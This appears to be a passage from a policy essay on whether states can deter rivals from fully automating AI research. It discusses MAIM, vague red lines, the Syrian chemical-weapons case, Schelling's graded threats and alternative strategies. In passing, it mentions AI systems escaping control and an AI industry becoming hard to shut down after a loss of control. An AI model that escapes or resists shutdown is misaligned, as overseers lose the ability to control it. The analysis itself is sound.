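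The loss *L* depends on what a dominant rival could do. James Fearon argues in the Kreps and colleagues collection that advanced AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so even a far stronger rival could not safely invade a country with nuclear weapons. If this halved *L* to 50, the state would not act at any value of *p*, because the expected saving would be only 30 even if the rival were certain to become dominant. But leaders act on what they believe, and a RAND study quoted in Import AI found that preventive attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think that change will be rapid and the first state's lead will last.

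Commercial use mainly affects *C*. An AI company's data centres may serve banks, hospitals and software firms in many countries, including the attacker's allies. The attacker's exporters may also depend on companies that would lose their AI services. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often work in the same way, so an attacker could not easily spare the civilian part.

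An attack would also do the attacker serious political harm. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. Covert sabotage would do less political harm if it stayed secret, but they note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

The cost *C* may also rise along with *p*, because better coding agents both speed up a laboratory's research and attract more customers. Suppose *C* starts at 30 and rises by 0.6 a month as businesses come to depend on the agents. The value of *p* at which the state acts then rises by 0.01 a month. The rival takes 30 months to reach it instead of 15, and by then *p* is 0.80. If *C* rises by 1.2 a month, *p* never reaches that value, and the state never has sufficient reason to attack, even if the rival publishes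 an exact account of its progress every month.

Costs are unlikely to keep rising in step for long. A state that fears complete subjugation may also accept a very large economic loss, since the loss from subjugation, *L*, would be larger still. But commercial growth gives a rival protection that a secret weapons programme lacks, without the rival having to hide anything.

### The chemical-weapons red line in Syria

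In Syria, small violations of a red line came before a large one. On 20 August 2012, during the country's civil war, President Barack Obama said that his calculations would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". This was closer to Schelling's "some gas" than to his "no gas", because Obama did not say how much counted as "a whole bunch".

In April 2013 the White House told Congress that U.S. intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. Obama wanted firmer evidence. In June his administration said with high confidence that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times in the previous year, and estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by increasing military support for the opposition.

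The United Nations had set up an investigation in March, but its inspectors did not reach Damascus until 18 August, after months of argument about where they could go. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. The American government put the number of dead at 1,429, while other counts were lower but still in the hundreds.

None of the earlier attacks had seemed serious enough to justify a war, and investigators had needed weeks or months to establish what had happened. Syria's leaders could reasonably have concluded that the United States would tolerate some use of chemical weapons, though nobody outside their government knows how much this influenced them.

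The Ghouta attack was the kind of dramatic step that salami tactics are meant to avoid, yet no American strike followed that year. The British Parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress to authorise a strike. Before Congress voted, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Even a clear crossing of the red line did not lead to a strike, because the likely losses from a war and the lack of political support weighed against one.

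The threat still achieved something. By June 2014, an international mission had shipped out Syria's declared chemical stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Syrian forces later attacked with chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin again. The United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. A state that fails to respond to small violations can therefore recover some of its influence.

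Ignoring small steps would be harder to recover from with automated AI research than with chemical weapons. Chemists can identify sarin, which has no commercial market, and the United States could still punish Syria after the Ghouta attack. If a state ignored small advances in AI until something equally unmistakable happened, its rival might already be dominant.

### Threats and war games to December 2026

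In early 2026, Mazarr thought that neither the United States nor China was yet considering preventive attacks on AI. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most accounts of Chinese thinking suggested that experts saw no serious strategic disadvantage approaching, and that they considered the spread of AI through the economy as important as the abilities of the best AI system. In the model's terms, both governments had a low *p*.

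By September the leaders of the United States and China were paying more attention to the danger. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited the White House that month to discuss AI and other subjects, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The national leaders who appealed for human control of AI that month also chose diplomacy.

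In the same month, an American expert openly proposed targeted military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) on the German technology site WinFuture. The strikes were meant to prevent a Chinese breakthrough to superintelligence, a later stage than the automation of research. An expert's proposal does not commit a government, though it may make the idea more familiar. Public statements are also an incomplete guide to policy, because a government can deliver a warning in private and has good reason not to admit to sabotage.

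Governments may not have decided what they would fight over. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, observes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received less rigorous attention than the technology.

War games give some idea of how governments might behave if they took the danger seriously. In the war game Intelligence Rising, teams usually play four actors in the AI race, including the American and Chinese governments. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". Deployment is a visible event that comes well after the automation of research, so these players seem to act late. They also do not face the consequences of a war, so they are probably readier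 to start one than real leaders would be.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a formal model of the rivalry between the United States and China. The model starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. The two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would give both the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable.

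Players in the single-round version need no red line because they sabotage each other regardless. But a state that will attack no matter what its rival does gives the rival no reason to hold back. The threat deters only if the rival can avoid the attack by stopping and knows roughly where to stop.

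## Threats that do not depend on a sharp line

In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja call it "categorically false" that deterrence requires highly precise red lines announced in advance. They describe deterrence as shaping what a rival believes about its risks. Precise lines, deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks can each do this, and they recommend all three. If they are right, the objection's third premise is false, and a threat can be credible even though no step towards full automation stands out from the rest.

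### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja begin with a case they consider unmistakable. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were building the next generation of AI without human help, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They don't say how small the fleet would have to be, or how much people would have to help, before the case became doubtful. They think a state can threaten disruption without settling this.

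Those who argue that deterrence can work without a sharp line use cyber deterrence as their main example. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival seems eager to test that threshold, and as of September 2025 no cyberattack had taken down the American power grid. They also point to the law, which requires people to act "reasonably" and influences their behaviour without defining the word.

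Talks can clarify a line that starts out vague. An American official might ask whether China would object to agents that run experiments unattended for a week, and then whether it would object if the agents also chose the experiments. Each answer would settle one case without a definition of full automation.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, if talks fail, a rival would learn from early, mild responses that it has gone too far. They think these responses would help even against a government determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. Such a government would have to spend money on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it kept fortifying the project while refusing talks and inspections, other states would have good evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more drastic.

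### Heaps and clear cases

This reply rests on an old point about vague words. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step a million times would show that a million grains are not a heap, which is absurd. Philosophers still disagree about whether "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can find or no exact boundary at all. People use the word successfully anyway, because they agree that a truckload is a heap and a spoonful is not. If a homeowner threatens to sue a neighbour for dumping a heap of sand on the drive, the neighbour will understand the threat.

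The objection's second premise compares each step towards full automation only with the step before it, so even if the premise is true, the beginning and end of the path can be very different. A laboratory where programmers accept suggested code one line at a time has clearly not automated its research, while one whose agents have built its last three models without any staff clearly has. A threat against the second laboratory has a definite meaning, even if governments would disagree about whether a laboratory that still employed four people had automated its research.

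The third premise is therefore too strong. A credible threat requires some cases that both sides would classify the same way, but such cases can exist even if no step in the automation differs in kind from the others.

But the clear case also has to arise early enough for a state to act on it. METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic with the company's cooperation. Suppose a rival government could recognise full automation equally fast and needed another four weeks to decide and respond. Its response would then take 15 weeks in total, which would leave 37 weeks to spare if fully automated research took a year to produce a decisive advantage, but would be two weeks too late if it took three months. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years, a range that includes both outcomes.

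They reply that if full automation proves to be too late a trigger, inspections would let states enforce earlier lines with a wider margin. An earlier line would give a state more time, but it would also fall among the doubtful cases, where agents do most of the research and people still do some.

A rival may also never fully automate its AI research if it can keep a few people at work and still gain most of the speedup. A threat that covered only full automation would then deter almost nothing, so it has to cover doubtful cases as well. Ambiguity is supposed to extend the threat to those cases by leaving the rival unsure which ones would bring a response.

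### Power grids, reasonable drivers and agreed lines

Nobody has said how much damage to a power grid would bring a nuclear response, but an attack on a grid starts at a particular time, someone has to order it, and people notice the outage. The same is true of an invasion of Taiwan. By contrast, the share of AI research done by coding agents rises with no particular starting time, and a laboratory's managers may never order the increase.

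Cyber deterrence has worked less well against smaller acts. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies in the United States, and in some cases had kept access for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a future crisis. The ambiguous threat did not prevent these preparations. It may have helped to prevent an attack, though a state at peace with the United States has little to gain from a blackout anyway. Gradual automation resembles the preparations more than an attack, because each step is quiet and falls well short of the act that the threat describes.

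The legal comparison fits better, since the law often deals with matters of degree. A driver required to keep to a reasonable speed can break the rule even where no numerical limit is posted, and a cautious driver slows down well before reaching a speed that might be unreasonable. With an exact limit, drivers would know how fast they could go. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point with tax law, which they call fragile because it doesn't use terms like "reasonable". They overstate the contrast, since American companies, for example, can deduct only "reasonable" salaries from their taxable income. But an exact threshold does encourage evasion. A laboratory that faced a limit of 90% AI-written code could stop at 89%, whereas under a vaguer limit it couldn't be sure that 89% was permitted.

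Courts make a standard like "reasonable" driving workable. A judge with no stake in the case hears both sides, follows earlier rulings and sets a penalty to match the offence, and other drivers learn from the result. Two nuclear powers have no such judge. Each government would decide for itself whether its rival had gone too far, using evidence it might refuse to show anyone, and its first decision could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney warn of confrontations in which the rules of engagement would be far less clear than they were in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

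Talks could supply some of what courts provide, because two governments could gradually build up a list of agreed cases. But the more precisely a government answers its rival's questions about where the line is, the easier it becomes for the rival to stop just short of it.

Vagueness also gives the deterring government an excuse to do nothing. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls superintelligence far murkier than a nuclear bomb and thinks governments would be tempted to pretend that it wasn't happening. A rival that expected this would ignore the threat. He adds that North Korea gambled, correctly, that nobody would escalate far enough to stop its nuclear programme. This example also shows that a clear signal doesn't guarantee a response, since a nuclear test is about as clear a signal as a government can get.

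Two states might also settle on a conventional line, which works simply because both recognise it. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which Gandhi is paid to take pills that each make him slightly more willing to commit murder. He can take a few safely if he picks an arbitrary limit, such as five pills, and has a friend destroy his most valuable possessions if he exceeds it. The United States and China could similarly agree that a person must approve every main training run, without claiming that research becomes dangerous at exactly that point. But after five pills Gandhi would like to set a new limit a little further on, and a government whose laboratories had reached an arbitrary line would also be tempted to move it. In 2026 the two governments had no such line.

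### Risk that rises with each step

Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a threat is usually weak if it leaves a rival to guess whether the state will act, because the state has admitted that it may not. If the state will still be free to decide when the time comes, and the rival advances in "moderate bites", the rival can guess that the state will prefer to let each bite pass.

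Schelling describes a different kind of threat, one that leaves something to chance. A state does something that raises the risk of a war neither side wants, and it cannot fully control whether that war breaks out. He compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, which gives the other a good reason to row.

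Schelling thought American troops in Europe worked this way. He saw them as a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of war increasing as the enemy moved from one wire to the next. Strategists usually described the troops as a single tripwire that would either set off a general war or fail. Schelling likewise thought of the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper, rather than the cliff edge others imagined. A person on the slope can tell that another step down is more dangerous without knowing where he will slip.

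This kind of threat suits an activity that also advances gradually. Suppose a state interferes more aggressively as its rival hands more of its research to agents, and each week of interference carries some risk of open conflict. For instance, an intrusion into a data centre might spread to a hospital's systems, or the rival might mistake it for the start of a larger attack. The table uses invented risks and assumes that the rival spends 26 weeks at each level.

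| Share of research that agents lead | Weekly risk of open conflict | Risk over 26 weeks | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| 75% | 1% | 23% | 31% |
| 95% | 3% | 55% | 69% |

A rival that could accept a total risk of 10% but not 31% would stop before it had spent half a year with agents leading 75% of its research, even though nobody had set a limit there. Measurement errors would also do less harm. If the state believed agents led 75% of the research when they actually led 65%, it would interfere somewhat too much. If it had instead promised to attack at 70%, the same error would lead it to attack a rival that had stayed within the limit.

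A graded threat also lets the rival comply in part, which helps to answer an objection from Rehman and colleagues' RAND commentary of March 2025. They argued that a rival has little reason to halt its AI development under threat, because halting loses it about as much as an attack would. Suppose a project is worth 100 to the rival if it fully automates its research and 70 if people keep doing part of the work, and that a successful attack leaves it with nothing. If the rival must end the whole project to avoid an attack, it gains nothing by complying. If it only has to keep people doing part of the work, it does better to comply whenever the chance of a successful attack is above 30%. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly propose to aim threats at especially risky methods, so that rivals turn to safer ones. But if full automation would bring dominance worth 300 to the rival, it would do better to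 comply only if the chance of a successful attack were above 77%.

### Where graded threats run into trouble

Small risks accumulate over a long confrontation. A weekly risk of 1% comes to about 2% over the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but to 41% over a year. Schelling notes that if a threat creates danger from the moment a state makes it, the total risk must stay bearable until the other side can comply. The automation of research has already gone on for years, so the weekly risk would have to be very low, perhaps too low to sway the other side.

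Schelling also distinguishes between threats that keep a rival from starting something and threats that make it stop. A state can make the first kind of threat and wait, but to make a rival stop, it usually has to begin the punishment and continue until the rival gives in. When the steps are small, a state is likely to notice late how far its rival has gone. It would then have to demand a retreat and act first to get it.

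A state that makes graded threats would also have to find the right amount of pressure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider the suggestion that carefully measured deterrence could keep the danger of escalation low. They are not much reassured, because nobody can reliably tell how much pressure is right. They also expect important AI projects to become better protected, partly because the developers' own AI systems will find and fix security flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a state would have only missiles left. Without the milder responses that a graded threat relies on, it would again face a single decision about whether to attack.

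Early responses are also weak as messages because the rival may not recognise them. Training runs often crash for ordinary reasons, as tens of thousands of jobs did at Anthropic after a routine upgrade. Anonymous damage may still deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but a laboratory that blames a software fault will repair it and carry on. To make clear that the rival had gone too far, the state behind the sabotage would have to admit responsibility, at least in private, and explain what it objected to. It would then lose the secrecy that makes covert sabotage less likely to provoke retaliation.

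Exercises give a hint of how a long campaign of mild sabotage might go. Abecassis of MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The interference became routine and slowed both sides' projects without stopping them. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt AI development in any scenario, though he calls this a limited sample.

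Slowing both sides has some value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to delay AI progress rather than end it, because algorithms and chips would keep improving, and they point out that researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer. But slowing both sides equally does not help the state that is behind. If sabotage slowed each side by a fifth, a state that had been six months behind would need seven and a half months to reach the leader's present position.

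Routine interference also loses its force as a warning. A laboratory that deals with foreign intrusions every week has no reason to interpret the latest one as a warning about its newest agents. By Schelling's reasoning, interference frightens a rival only while it might escalate, and after a year of sabotage without a war, both sides may conclude that it won't. He warns against that conclusion, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Governments could still make that mistake and treat sabotage as a routine hazard of research.

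### Strategies that need no line

In their commentary, Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and warned that they could start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that a threat to stop it is self-defence. They add that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push rivals towards conflict whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. The second point is fair, so critics need an alternative that makes conflict less likely, and two of the commentary's three authors have since helped to propose one.

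Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Each would learn as much as it could about the other's progress and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Above all, each would make itself hard to cripple by dispersing, concealing and defending its AI infrastructure, strengthening its network security, and preparing essential services to keep running after an attack.

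Neither government would have to decide when research had become fully automated, because no level of automation would trigger an attack. Resilience also helps against terrorists and AI systems that escape control, which Mazarr considers more likely to cause trouble than a sudden shift of power. He accepts that the two countries don't trust each other enough to rely on promises alone.

Under Mazarr's proposal, each state gives up its means of stopping a rival that is pulling ahead. He considers this risk acceptable because he expects superintelligence to arrive slowly and unevenly, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. He concedes that leaders might behave differently if a single, profound threshold forced them to face the possibility of strategic defeat. If research began to accelerate sharply, a state that had followed his advice would have a promise to keep and could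 no longer easily find or damage its rival's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, and this state would have less of that leverage.

The strategy also requires each country to follow the other's progress, which will be harder if both hide and scatter their data centres. The danger would be greater if only one of them adopted the strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival as belligerent if it fortified its projects and refused demands for openness, so a government that followed their advice could mistake Mazarr's defensive measures for preparations to seize dominance.

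Frelinger and Mueller published their AGI Rideout strategy at RAND in April 2026. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster and leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race to artificial general intelligence or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which may change quickly. Developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable inspired the strategy.

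The strategy still relies on deterrence, but it tries to deter aggression by an adversary armed with advanced AI. Both governments would recognise an attack with new weapons, so most of the difficulty about red lines disappears. But the United States would have to let its rival acquire the weapons and trust its own defences to keep up. If the rival's research ran ten times as fast as before, new weapons might arrive faster than anyone could develop countermeasures. The strategy also gives up on restraining research that could end in a loss of control, and if that happened, an AI industry that can survive sabotage would be harder for anyone to shut down.
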